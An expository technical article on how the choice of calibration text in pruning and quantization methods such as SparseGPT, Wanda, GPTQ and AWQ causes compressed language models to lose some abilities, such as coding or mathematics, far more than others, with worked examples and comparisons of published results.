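# Calibration data as a cause of selective ability loss in compressed language models

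## Compression, calibration sets and the question of separable abilities

Post-training compression makes a trained language model smaller without training it again, mainly to reduce cost. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, estimate that a model with 175 billion parameters takes up at least 320 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so running it requires five large data-centre graphics cards. Retraining a model of that size is extremely expensive, while compressing it takes a few hours. Compression also damages the model, and it can damage some abilities much more than others.

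Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of selective ability loss in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. They took Meta's open model LLaMA-3.1-8B and set 60 percent of the weights in its layers to zero, using 128 passages of web text to choose which ones. The pruned model kept about 84 percent of the original's score on commonsense questions but less than half a percent of its score on writing short programs.

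This result could be evidence of how the network organises its abilities, if programming and common sense depend on partly different weights and the pruning happened to hit the programming weights harder. The loss may instead mostly reflect the choice of calibration text, because the method kept whatever mattered for processing web prose and did nothing to protect the weights that programming needed.

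Xu and colleagues also ran the same procedure with an equal mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics instead of the web text, and the model kept about half of its programming score. This is strong evidence for the second reading, at least in this case, but it doesn't rule out the first. If every ability used every weight equally, it's hard to see how changing the text could preserve one ability so much more than another. So the weights are probably specialised to some degree, but it's unclear how much, and whether that specialisation amounts to a separate ability in any interesting sense.

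If the pattern of loss comes from the model, it should be much the same whichever calibration text the engineers use, and it should also appear with a compression method that uses no text. If it comes from the procedure, it should change with the text. A crossed design, which measures every ability under every choice of text, can distinguish these explanations far better than a single compressed model can.

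### Pruning, quantization and removing experts

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weights. Pruning sets some of those weights to zero or removes whole components, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. Unstructured pruning can zero a weight anywhere in a table. Graphics cards gain little speed from that, so engineers often impose a pattern such as 2:4, where two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero (a sparsity of 50 percent).

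The obvious way to prune a model is to remove its smallest weights, which is called magnitude pruning. This method is calibration-free, meaning it needs no sample of text, but it does badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh found that it could remove at most 10 percent of the weights in OPT-175B, a 2022 model from Meta, before accuracy suffered significantly. Their own method, SparseGPT, could remove up to 60 percent.

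*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a rival method named Wanda, explains the failure using a neuron with two inputs. If one input is usually far larger than the other, a small weight on the large input can contribute more to the output than a large weight on the small input, and magnitude pruning then removes the wrong weight. The weights alone don't show how large the inputs are, so someone has to run text through the model and measure them.

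Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so each weight must take one of a few permitted values. Rounding every weight to the nearest permitted value requires no sample text, but Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, found that this method collapses at 3 bits on models of around 175 billion parameters. Their own method, also called GPTQ, uses sample text to compensate for each rounding error by adjusting the weights not yet quantized. It reduced OPT-175B to about 63 gigabytes with little increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some schemes also quantize the activations, the intermediate values passed between layers as the model processes text. These schemes also use the sample text to identify the range of values that the activations take, according to He, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Preserving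 LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*.

Mixture-of-experts models can be compressed by removing larger units than single weights. Some or all layers of such a model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. Since most experts are unused for any given token, expert pruning tries to find and delete those that rarely matter. Methods that judge experts by their behavior on sample text have the same problem as methods that judge single weights this way, because an expert that does little on web prose may do a great deal on something else.

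### The usual calibration text

The sample of text used in all these procedures is the calibration set, and the corpus it comes from is the calibration source. Many methods use the set to keep reconstruction error low. This error is the squared difference between a layer's outputs before and after compression, summed over the calibration set, so it doesn't include errors on other kinds of text.

The calibration set is small, commonly 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, according to *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023). That is 262,144 tokens, or perhaps two novels' worth. Engineers usually draw the set at random from web text or from a mixed corpus like those used to train models. C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, is the most familiar source, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is another. Lin, Tang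 and colleagues (2023) used a small sample of the Pile, a large mixed training corpus, for their quantization method, AWQ.

Frantar and Alistarh had a reasonable motive for choosing generic text. They wanted their tests to stay "zero-shot", meaning that the compression procedure had seen no examples of the test tasks. Calibrating and then testing on mathematics problems would have looked like cheating. The choice then spread through the literature for similarly good reasons. Frantar and Alistarh followed the GPTQ recipe, and Sun and colleagues used exactly the same calibration data as SparseGPT to compare the two pruning methods fairly. As a result, the calibration source stayed fixed in the comparisons that established the methods.

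Practical tools have since moved away from a single inherited corpus. LLM Compressor is a compression library from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models. Its documentation, *Choosing your dataset*, sets no fixed default. It suggests starting with 128 to 256 samples from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and trying something else if the result disappoints. It also recommends text that represents the intended use, such as code datasets for coding models. A user in a hurry will probably take the first suggestion and calibrate on chat rather than on web pages, which the original GPTQ experiments used.

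| Method or tool | Kind of compression | Calibration source | Amount | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Quantization | C4 | 128 × 2,048 tokens | Frantar and colleagues |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | C4 | 128 × 2,048 tokens | Frantar and Alistarh |
| Wanda | Pruning | C4, the same set as SparseGPT | 128 sequences | Sun and colleagues |
| AWQ | Quantization | The Pile | A "small" set; 16 sequences were enough in one test | Lin and colleagues |
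| LLM Compressor | Quantization, several methods | No fixed default; UltraChat as a starting point | 128–256 samples to start | vLLM |

### Arguing from damage to separate abilities

Neuropsychologists were inferring separate abilities from selective damage long before language models existed. They studied patients who lost one ability after a brain injury but kept another, a pattern called a single dissociation. Some patients, for example, speak only haltingly after an injury to the left frontal lobe but follow much of what others say to them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that producing speech and understanding it rely on different machinery, because producing speech might simply be harder, and any injury might impair the harder task first.

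A double dissociation partly answers that worry. It requires a second kind of damage with the reverse effect. Some patients with injuries further back, in the temporal lobe, speak fluently but understand poorly. Difficulty alone can't explain both groups, because speaking and understanding can't each be harder than the other. This is why researchers value double dissociations, and why a compressed model that can still chat but can no longer do arithmetic looks so much like evidence of how the model is organised internally.

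The difficulty problem also applies to the opening example, and the scoring complicates it further. Xu and colleagues report retention, the compressed model's score on a task divided by the original model's score. One of the two tests behind their commonsense figure is PIQA, which offers two answers to each question. A model that only guessed would still get about half of them right, whereas a guessed program would score almost nothing. When guessing earns this much on one of the tests, a selective loss, meaning a much larger drop in one ability than in another after the same compression, can look larger than it is. The comparison between code scores after web-text calibration and after balanced calibration doesn't have this problem, because the test is the same both times.

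Xu and colleagues' results also resemble a double dissociation. Calibrating on C4 preserves performance on their general-text tests better, and on mathematics worse, than calibrating on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. But the analogy with brain injury fails in an important way. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove based partly on the activity that the calibration text produces, whereas a stroke does not select tissue by how active it was during a sample of the patient's conversation. When the experimenter calibrates on mathematics, the method preserves what mathematics uses, so some of the pattern comes from the choice of calibration set.

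### Why the cause is easy to miss

For several years the standard view was that the choice of calibration text hardly mattered. Frantar and colleagues described GPTQ as "task-agnostic" because it uses only a tiny amount of randomly chosen data. That reasoning seems hasty, since the data still comes from web pages, and choosing pages at random does not help with abilities that web pages rarely exercise.

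Frantar and Alistarh pruned one model, OPT-2.7B, to 50 percent sparsity five times with different random draws of calibration text, and got a perplexity of 13.52 with a standard deviation of 0.075. They concluded that SparseGPT is "quite robust to the precise calibration data being used". But every draw came from C4, and they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the experiment couldn't have detected a collapse in programming ability. Sun and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 256 and found that Wanda worked tolerably even with one (a perplexity of 7.66, against 7.26 in their standard setup). This shows how little calibration text Wanda needs, but not whether the kind of text matters.

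Lin and colleagues were early dissenters, warning that GPTQ may overfit its calibration set. They tested this by calibrating on either abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, or emails from the energy company Enron, then measuring perplexity on both. With GPTQ at 3 bits, perplexity was 2.3 to 4.9 points higher when the calibration and test sources differed than when they matched. With AWQ, the difference was 0.5 to 0.6 points. Lin and colleagues were promoting AWQ, and perplexity on emails does not directly measure an ability. Still, their small crossed design showed that the source of the calibration data made a difference, which repeated draws from C4 could not have shown.

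Williams and Aletras went much further, testing four compression methods on nine models with ten separate calibration sets from each of five sources, for a total of 1,800 compressed models. Even among sets drawn from C4 alone, the accuracy of a pruned LLaMA-7B on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 66.4 to 73.0 percent, whereas Frantar and Alistarh had reported a tiny spread in perplexity. Williams and Aletras concluded that performance can vary substantially with the calibration data. Xu and colleagues, citing the same work three years later, describe the effects of calibration data as modest. Both descriptions are defensible. Accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably, but when Williams and Aletras averaged over tasks, LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT scored between 52.0 and 54.0 percent for all five sources, and the quantized models differed even less. Their sources were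 also fairly alike (web pages, news, Wikipedia and general training mixtures), and none of their tasks involved programming or mathematics. As late as 2025, He and colleagues still wrote that conventional methods assume robustness to calibration data by default.

Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways that averages hide the effect. First, an average may leave out the ability that collapsed. In their SparseGPT experiments at 60 percent sparsity, mean accuracy on two commonsense tests differed by only 2.85 points across four choices of calibration text, while retention on code ranged from 0.4 to 52.3 percent. Second, an average may include every ability but barely change, because gains in one cancel losses in another. Under Wanda, also at 60 percent sparsity, C4, Wikipedia and two mathematics sources gave total retention scores within one point of each other, but they differed by about 7 points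 on general text, 7 on code and nearly 6 on mathematics.

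## How calibration data decides which weights are damaged

Most calibrated methods compress a model one layer at a time, because adjusting the whole model at once takes too much memory. The activations that the calibration set sends into a layer form a matrix X, with a row for each of the layer's inputs and a column for each token of text. If W is the layer's table of weights, its outputs on the calibration set are WX. Compression then means finding a cheaper table Ŵ that makes

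‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. This is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences, in symbols. As Williams and Aletras explain, pruning and quantization share this objective and differ only in the constraint on Ŵ: enough zeros for pruning, permitted values for quantization.

If compression put no constraint on the weights, the calibration text wouldn't matter, because keeping the original weights gives zero error on any text. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves for quantization that two texts can single out different best choices only if the permitted values exclude the original weights. Compression forces the layer's weights to change, and the calibration text determines which changes produce the least error on that text.

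The matrix H = XXᵀ, where X holds a layer's inputs on the calibration text, shows which weight changes add no error on that text. Its diagonal entries measure how active each input is, and the others measure how much two inputs rise and fall together. If compression changes one row of weights by d, the squared error it adds to the output is dHdᵀ. An input that is zero throughout the calibration text contributes nothing to this error, so its weights can change by any amount. Similarly, if two inputs are always equal on the calibration text, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount leaves every calibration output unchanged. These changes can cause errors on other text, where the input that was zero may be active or the two equal inputs may differ.

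In practice, GPTQ slightly penalizes damage in these unused directions because it adds a small constant to the diagonal of H, equal to 1 percent of the diagonal's average value. Frantar and colleagues introduced this step, which they call dampening, to keep the arithmetic stable, but it also slightly favors weights close to the originals.

It's less clear how many directions the calibration text leaves unconstrained. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (Shin et al., 2024) calls the layer-wise problem "highly underdetermined" because a layer has many more parameters than there are calibration data. That seems overstated, because each row of weights is a separate problem. Many rows in LLaMA-7B have 4,096 weights, and the calibration set of 262,144 tokens supplies 64 equations per weight. But when all the text is alike, many of those equations probably nearly repeat one another, which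 would leave some directions poorly constrained.

### What each method takes from the text

Magnitude pruning and round-to-nearest quantization do not use the calibration text. Round-to-nearest calculates even the spacing between permitted values from the weights, usually from the range of the weights in each small group.

AWQ also rounds each weight to a nearby value, but it rescales the weights first. Doubling all the weights on one input and halving the input leaves the layer's output unchanged. Rounding the doubled weights introduces about the same error as before, because the spacing between the allowed values usually stays the same, but the halved input halves the effect of that error. The size of the weights is a poor indicator of which inputs need this protection. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but kept 1 percent of the input channels in 16-bit form. Choosing those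 channels by the size of their activations gave a perplexity of 11.39. Choosing them by the size of their weights gave 22.37, hardly better than the 23.54 without protection.

AWQ sets each input's scale to its average activation size on the calibration text, raised to a power α. It tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the lowest reconstruction error. Too much scaling makes the model worse, because the enlarged weights can widen the rounding step for their neighbours. When Lin and colleagues doubled the scale of the most active 1 percent of channels, perplexity fell to 11.92, but quadrupling it gave 12.36. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the formula that also divides by the average size of the weights, raised to the power 1 − α, so at α = 0 the scales depend on the weights alone. In either version,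 the text affects how finely AWQ rounds the weights on each input, but apart from some clipping of extreme values, no weight ends up much more than half a step from its original value.

Wanda gives each weight the score

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j: the square root of its summed squares over all calibration tokens. Within each row, meaning among the weights that feed one output, it removes the lowest-scoring share and leaves the survivors exactly as they were. The text again supplies one number per input, but this number helps to decide whether a weight survives at all. Every row of the layer uses the same norms, so an input that is quiet on the calibration text tends to lose weights throughout the layer. There is a limit to this. Sun and colleagues note that in large language models a few activations are about 100 times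 larger than typical ones. Weights on those inputs survive almost regardless of their size, and to the extent that the same inputs dominate on every kind of text, that part of the ranking doesn't depend on the calibration source.

SparseGPT uses the whole of H, including the entries that record how inputs move together. Frantar and Alistarh took its two main formulas from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993. Suppose the method removes a weight w on input m and adjusts the other weights in the row as well as possible. The error this adds is

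w² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

where [H⁻¹]ₘₘ is the diagonal entry for input m in the inverse of H. Dividing by that entry is the same as multiplying by the part of input m's activity that the other inputs can't predict. A large weight on a very active input can therefore be cheap to remove, provided that on the calibration text some other combination of inputs always moves with it. The other formula gives the adjustment to the remaining weights:

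δ = −(w / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) × (column m of H⁻¹)

When SparseGPT removes a weight, it shifts that weight's contribution onto the inputs that can stand in for it. It works through the columns of the weight table from left to right, 128 at a time. In each block, it marks the weights whose removal would add the least error, sets them to zero, and updates the weights further to the right. Its later choices therefore depend on weights it has already adjusted using the calibration text.

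Sun and colleagues show that if H keeps only its diagonal and there is no dampening, the SparseGPT error becomes the square of the Wanda score. Wanda in effect ranks weights as SparseGPT does, but ignores correlations between inputs and leaves out the update.

GPTQ applies the same mathematics to rounding. Its formulas replace the removed weight w with the rounding error, which is w minus its nearest permitted value. GPTQ rounds every weight, and it uses a fixed order because Frantar and colleagues found that a carefully chosen order gained little on large layers. The calibration text therefore determines how GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors, not which weights it rounds. An adjustment can move a weight past the midpoint between two permitted values, so that it rounds to the other value.

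| Method | What the calibration text supplies | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, round-to-nearest | Nothing | Nothing |
| AWQ | The average size of each input, and the choice of α | How finely the weights on each input are rounded |
| Wanda | The norm of each input | Which weights disappear |
| GPTQ | All of H | The values to which weights round, through compensation |
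| SparseGPT | All of H | Which weights disappear, and the values of those that remain |

The table lists the methods roughly from least to most influenced by the calibration text. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda takes 4,096 numbers from the text, while H contains about 8.4 million distinct ones. The order is approximate because the amount of compression also matters, and a method that deletes 60 percent of the weights can do more damage than one that rounds them to 4 bits. The measurements so far fit this order. When Lin and colleagues calibrated on medical abstracts and tested on emails, GPTQ's performance fell more than AWQ's. Xu and colleagues found a wider spread between calibration sources under SparseGPT than under Wanda.

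The influence of the calibration text can also build up through the model. After Wanda prunes one layer, it uses that layer's outputs to compute the norms for the next. Wanda therefore scores later layers using activations that earlier pruning, guided by the same text, has already distorted.

### A worked example with two weights

For example, a unit with two inputs and weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 adds its inputs. If the inputs are (3, 1) on prose and (1, 3) on code, the unit uses both weights and outputs 4 for both kinds of text.

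If Wanda has to remove one weight and is calibrated on prose, w₁ scores 3 and w₂ scores 1, so it removes w₂. The unit then outputs 3 on prose, an error of 25 percent, and 1 on code, an error of 75 percent. If Wanda is calibrated on code, it removes w₁ instead, and the unit outputs 3 on code and 1 on prose.

This is a double dissociation. The intact unit needed both weights for both kinds of text, but an observer who had only the two damaged units might well conclude, wrongly, that w₁ handles prose and w₂ handles code. The result does depend on a real difference, since code drives the second input three times as hard as prose does. If the two kinds of text produced identical activations, changing the calibration source couldn't change the outcome. But a difference in how strongly they use shared inputs is enough to produce the whole pattern.

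SparseGPT would also refit the surviving weight. With prose as the calibration text, it would remove w₂ and set w₁ to 4/3, which makes 3 × w₁ equal 4. The error on prose falls to zero. On code, the output rises from 1 to 1.33, so the error falls only from 75 to 67 percent.

| Calibration text and procedure | Weights afterwards | Error on prose | Error on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, no refitting | (1, 0) | 25% | 75% |
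| Code, no refitting | (0, 1) | 75% | 25% |
| Prose, with refitting | (4/3, 0) | 0% | 67% |
| Code, with refitting | (0, 4/3) | 67% | 0% |

Refitting on prose helps code a little here, but only because the two code inputs happen to share a sign. On prose, the second input is always a third of the first, so adding a third to w₁ exactly replaces what w₂ contributed. If the code input were instead (−1, 3), the intact unit would give 2. Removing w₂ without refitting would give −1, an error of 3, and refitting on prose would give −1.33, an error of 3.33. The error on prose would still fall to zero, so the engineer could not detect the problem from the calibration set.

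The refit moved the weights from (1, 1) to (4/3, 0), a change of (1/3, −1). The dot product of this change with the prose input (3, 1) is zero, so the change lies entirely in a direction in which the prose input has no component.

With prose as the only calibration text, SparseGPT could also remove w₁ and raise w₂ to 4, which again gives exactly 4 on prose. On the original code input (1, 3), that unit would give 12 instead of 4, an error of 200 percent. This solution and (4/3, 0) both have zero reconstruction error, but dampening favours (4/3, 0) because it changes the weights less. The damage to an ability left out of the calibration set can therefore depend on a small constant originally added for numerical stability.

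Wanda avoids this risk because it ignores correlations between inputs and never refits the remaining weights. Two texts with inputs of (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same norms, so Wanda would prune the same weight with either one, whereas SparseGPT would adjust the remaining weight in opposite directions. However, Wanda fits the calibration text itself less closely, with 25 percent error in the example instead of none.

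Magnitude pruning can also produce a selective loss. If w₂ is 0.9 instead, the intact unit outputs 3.9 on prose and 3.7 on code. Magnitude pruning removes w₂ because it is the smaller weight. The prose output then falls to 3, an error of 23 percent, and the code output falls to 1, an error of 73 percent. Changing the calibration text cannot prevent this, because magnitude pruning doesn't use any. Wanda calibrated on code would have kept w₂, because it scores w₂ at 2.7 and w₁ at 1.

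Large models show something similar. When Xu and colleagues removed the smallest 60 percent of the weights in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using magnitude alone, the model kept 55 percent of its commonsense score, though much of that could be guessing, and none of its programming score. A selective loss without calibration data rules out the calibration text as the cause, but not the procedure, because removing the smallest weights is also a choice. In the example, a rule that removed the largest weight would damage prose but not code.

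### Why a closer fit can give a worse model

So far, low reconstruction error has served as the measure of a good compressed model. This measure fails most obviously when the model processes text unlike the calibration set, but it can fail even when a method reaches the lowest possible error.

Zhao and colleagues construct a case with two weights, illustrated here with round numbers. Suppose the weights are (−0.1, 1), the permitted values are 0 and 1, and the only calibration input is (1, 0.1), for which the original output is 0. Rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value gives (0, 1) and an output of 0.1. Setting both weights to zero gives an output of 0, which matches the original, so a method that minimises reconstruction error would choose it. But on the input (0, 1), the original weights and the nearest-value rounding both give 1, while the zeroed weights give 0. The method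 would remove the second weight, which needed no rounding, because its only effect on the calibration input was to cancel the first weight's contribution.

The error can also be misleading on the calibration text itself, because it measures changes in one layer's outputs, not in the model's predictions. It counts all of the layer's outputs equally, but later layers may barely use some and amplify others, so a small error in an amplified output can do more harm than a large error in one that is barely used. Errors in different layers can also cancel or reinforce each other. Task accuracy is related to the error even less directly, since it changes only when the accumulated error is large enough to change the model's top-ranked answer.

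Zhao and colleagues tested whether lowering a layer's reconstruction error improves the whole model. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, quantized to 3 bits with AWQ and calibrated on WikiText. They changed some of the rounded values in one layer at a time to reduce its reconstruction error further, testing 16 layers with two calibration sets each. In 18 of the 32 cases, the error fell but the model's perplexity rose on the same text used for calibration. In a larger test, they made five altered versions of each of the model's 112 layers, all with lower reconstruction error than before. On held-out Wikipedia text, 413 of these 560 replacements made the AWQ model worse. When they started from GPTQ instead, 264 did.

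These numbers suggest that beyond a certain point, further reductions in error are a poor guide to whether the model has improved. For AWQ, they accompanied a worse model more often than not. The numbers don't show that lower error is generally harmful, since the result for GPTQ is close to chance and the model had already been through a method that greatly reduces error.

Reducing the error clearly helps when it is still large. Shin and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50 percent sparsity by magnitude, then refitted the surviving weights on C4, one block of layers at a time, using the original model's activations as inputs. The normalised final error fell from 8.08 to 0.63, and mean accuracy on seven tasks rose from 46.9 to 54.7 percent. When they did the same to a model pruned with SparseGPT, the error fell from 2.86 to 0.48 and perplexity improved, but mean accuracy slipped from 55.5 to 54.9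 percent. They suspect that SparseGPT has already fitted its weights so heavily to the calibration data that more fitting mostly makes the model sensitive to a change of text.

They then refitted neighbouring blocks together. On the SparseGPT model, this cut the calibration error again, from 0.48 to 0.37, but the error on Wikipedia text rose from 2.30 to 2.53. Part of that rise could come from the switch from web pages to Wikipedia. However, perplexity on unseen C4 text also rose, from 8.55 to 8.71, so the weights had probably overfitted the 256 calibration passages. On OPT-125M, a far smaller model, the same step lowered the error on both texts.

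A larger calibration set should reduce overfitting to particular passages, but it doesn't necessarily prevent selective ability loss, as Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) prove. Suppose one set of rounded weights, A, has the lowest expected reconstruction error on the calibration source, while another set, B, does better on the measure the engineer cares about. As the calibration set grows, a method that minimises the error exactly will eventually select A every time. A's disadvantage against B won't shrink, because more samples only improve the estimate of reconstruction error on that source. About a hundred passages may be enough to measure which inputs web text uses, and another thousand web pages would add very little information about code. The theorem assumes that A and B differ and doesn't show how often they do in real models, but it covers any fixed measure of performance, including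 the model's loss on text from the calibration source.

They quantized Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 4 bits with GPTQ, then adjusted the rounded values to lower only the reconstruction error, using between 16 and 256 sequences of calibration text. The larger sets allowed bigger reductions in error relative to GPTQ, yet perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. A collapse that large is surprising for a 4-bit model. It is also hard to interpret, because it comes from one model and one search procedure, and the procedure may have partly caused the collapse.

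Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy, DRQ, that tests the mechanism indirectly. It starts from a quantized model and adjusts the rounded values again, with an added penalty for the largest error that a limited change in the inputs could cause. The limit is looser in directions that the calibration text barely used, so the penalty protects the weights that reconstruction error leaves unprotected. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ and calibrated on WikiText, DRQ cut perplexity on C4 from 30.3 to 22.1. It also raised mean accuracy on seven tasks from 55.8 to 60.2 percent, against 66.5 percent for the original model. These gains suggest that damage in the neglected directions is harmful. At 4 bits the gains in accuracy were all below one point, as expected if mild rounding leaves little damage to redistribute. All seven tasks offer a fixed set of answers, so it's unclear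 whether the same protection would preserve an ability like programming.

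## Pruning single weights: which abilities survive under which calibration source

Williams and Aletras also did not test programming. They pruned their models to the 2:4 pattern and found that the calibration set changed a model's mean accuracy by only a few points. Depending on the model, the gap between the best and worst of their 50 calibration sets was 2.4 to 4.8 points under SparseGPT and 0.6 to 2.9 points under Wanda. The gap between two sources was widest for Vicuna-7B, a chat model, which averaged 52.7 percent after calibration on news articles and 56.3 percent after calibration on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus.

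Scores on individual tasks varied more, even when the source stayed the same. Across the ten C4 samples that gave LLaMA-7B such different BoolQ scores under SparseGPT, its accuracy on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7 to 61.7 percent. RTE has few questions, so chance probably accounts for part of that range. Vicuna-7B calibrated on ten samples of news had an even wider range on BoolQ, from 57.0 to 71.6 percent, though its perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed (12.72, with a standard deviation of 0.18).

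Those ten models probably don't differ in any interesting ability, since all ten samples were news articles. BoolQ has only two answers, so a slight shift towards one of them could move accuracy by several points. A five-point difference on one task, with one calibration set per source, is therefore weak evidence about the sources, because it could be noise.

The same data showed an early sign of a trade-off between perplexity and task accuracy. Under SparseGPT, calibrating on Wikipedia gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text for all six LLaMA and Vicuna models, but the lowest mean task accuracy for five of them. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 9.96 and an accuracy of 52.0 percent when calibrated on Wikipedia, compared with 11.06 and 53.9 percent when calibrated on C4. For the three OPT models, calibrating on Wikipedia gave poor results on both measures.

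### Matching the calibration text to a subject

He et al. (2025) calibrated on three question sets: CommonsenseQA, MathQA (mathematics problems) and CodeQA (questions about code). They compressed the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested every ability after calibrating on each set. The mathematics score is an average over three sets of problems, and the code score is an average over HumanEval and MBPP, two tests that run short programs written by the model. The table gives the scores for LLaMA3-8B, with WikiText as the general English baseline.

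| Method | Calibration source | Commonsense | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | WikiText | 41.85 | 19.18 | 15.34 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 45.23 | 17.45 | 13.76 |
| | MathQA | 39.62 | 23.56 | 14.21 |
| | CodeQA | 38.95 | 16.82 | 19.28 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | WikiText | 65.23 | 31.22 | 34.83 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 68.75 | 28.36 | 31.42 |
| | MathQA | 63.21 | 36.92 | 32.18 |
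| | CodeQA | 62.84 | 29.75 | 39.26 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | WikiText | 65.26 | 36.46 | 38.71 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 69.37 | 34.21 | 36.22 |
| | MathQA | 64.15 | 41.85 | 35.89 |
| | CodeQA | 63.92 | 33.42 | 44.62 |

Calibration data on each subject improves the matching ability and harms the other two. The same was true of Wanda with a 4:8 pattern, in which four of every eight neighbouring weights are zero. MathQA raised mathematics by 4.5 points, and CodeQA raised code by 3.8. The result also held for Qwen2.5-7B under all four methods. Across both models, all 24 matched combinations scored above WikiText and all 48 mismatched ones scored below it. WikiText always gave the best perplexity.

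This pattern is unusually tidy for averages of five runs, especially since HumanEval has only 164 problems. But it would be unlikely if the subject of the calibration text had no effect.

The 4-bit models gained at least as many points as the pruned ones, but the pruned models gained more relative to their starting scores. Calibrating on MathQA raised mathematics scores by about 23 percent under SparseGPT, 18 percent under GPTQ and 15 percent under AWQ. He et al. suggest that pruning is more sensitive to calibration data because it removes weights outright, while quantization only approximates them.

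The pruned models in this experiment are also surprisingly weak. When calibrated on WikiText, the SparseGPT model scored less than two-thirds of what the GPTQ model scored on commonsense questions, although only half its weights were zero. Xu and colleagues removed 60 percent of the weights from a similar model and kept over 80 percent of its commonsense score. Their tests were easier, which may or may not explain the whole difference. It's safer to compare calibration sources within a study than scores across studies.

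He et al. explain their results by proposing that good calibration text triggers the activation patterns typical of the intended use, as well as many different patterns. This fits how Wanda and SparseGPT work, since both use the text only to obtain activations. He et al. built a selection method, COLA, on this idea. Its last step runs candidate passages through the uncompressed model, groups them into 128 clusters by their activations, and keeps the passage nearest the centre of each cluster.

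COLA helped, but less than changing the subject of the calibration text. For LLaMA3-8B under SparseGPT, replacing WikiText with random MathQA text raised the mathematics score by 4.38 points, and choosing the text with COLA added another 1.51. Some of that additional gain may not come from using activations to choose the text, because COLA also adds worked reasoning to some of it.

Another part of the explanation is much less convincing. He and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the weights of the model's feed-forward layers and linked low frequencies to basic language ability and high frequencies to mathematics and code. But the order of the neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their connections changes the frequencies but not the model's behaviour, so it's hard to see how a frequency band could correspond to mathematics.

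The trade-off between subjects can be avoided. He and colleagues also calibrated on problems graded by difficulty. When LLaMA3-8B was pruned with SparseGPT, calibrating on the hardest third instead of WikiText improved commonsense, mathematics and code by 5.7, 8.4 and 3.5 percent of the baseline scores, but perplexity rose by 12.1 percent. A mixture of easy and hard problems kept most of the gains and raised perplexity by only 4.2 percent.

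### Four abilities at 60 percent sparsity

Xu and colleagues removed a larger share of the weights and compared 15 public calibration sources, as well as mixtures. They computed retention for each test and averaged the results within four groups. The general group combines TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with two versions of LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, so two-thirds of the general score comes from LAMBADA. The commonsense group combines PIQA and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The code group is again HumanEval and MBPP. The mathematics group combines GSM8K with Minerva, a harder set. The total is the simple average of the four group scores.

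The table shows the percentage of each ability that LLaMA-3.1-8B retained at 60 percent sparsity. Every row except the first shows pruning with SparseGPT. Each figure is a mean over eight random draws of calibration text, with a standard deviation of at most 1.25 points, so the noise that Williams and Aletras found can't explain the large differences.

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Total |
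|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (magnitude pruning) | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| IGSP (text written by the model) | 56.1 | 85.5 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 57.1 |

Pruning this model the standard way, using SparseGPT with C4, preserves four times as much general ability as magnitude pruning but no more coding ability. Calibrating on MetaMath instead of C4 raises mathematics by 38 points and lowers general ability by 14.5 points.

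The magnitude baseline should be treated with some caution. Most ARC-Easy questions have four options, and the original model scores roughly 80 percent on ARC-Easy and PIQA together, so guessing should give a commonsense retention of about 47 percent. LLaMA-3.1-8B retains only 20.4 percent, and it's unclear what could cause this other than a scoring fault or a systematic preference for wrong answers.

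In these results mathematics text also helps preserve code ability, contrary to what He and colleagues found. MetaMath retained 19.9 percent of code ability, against 7.1 percent for Wikipedia. The disagreement remains at the lower sparsity of 40 percent, where GSM8K text retained 76.3 percent and WikiText 72.3 percent, whereas MathQA text always lowered the code score in He and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used instruction-tuned models rather than base models, and a different mathematics set. Even closely related sets can have quite different effects. MetaMath comes from GSM8K's training questions, yet at the higher sparsity it preserved nearly twice as much code ability as GSM8K did.

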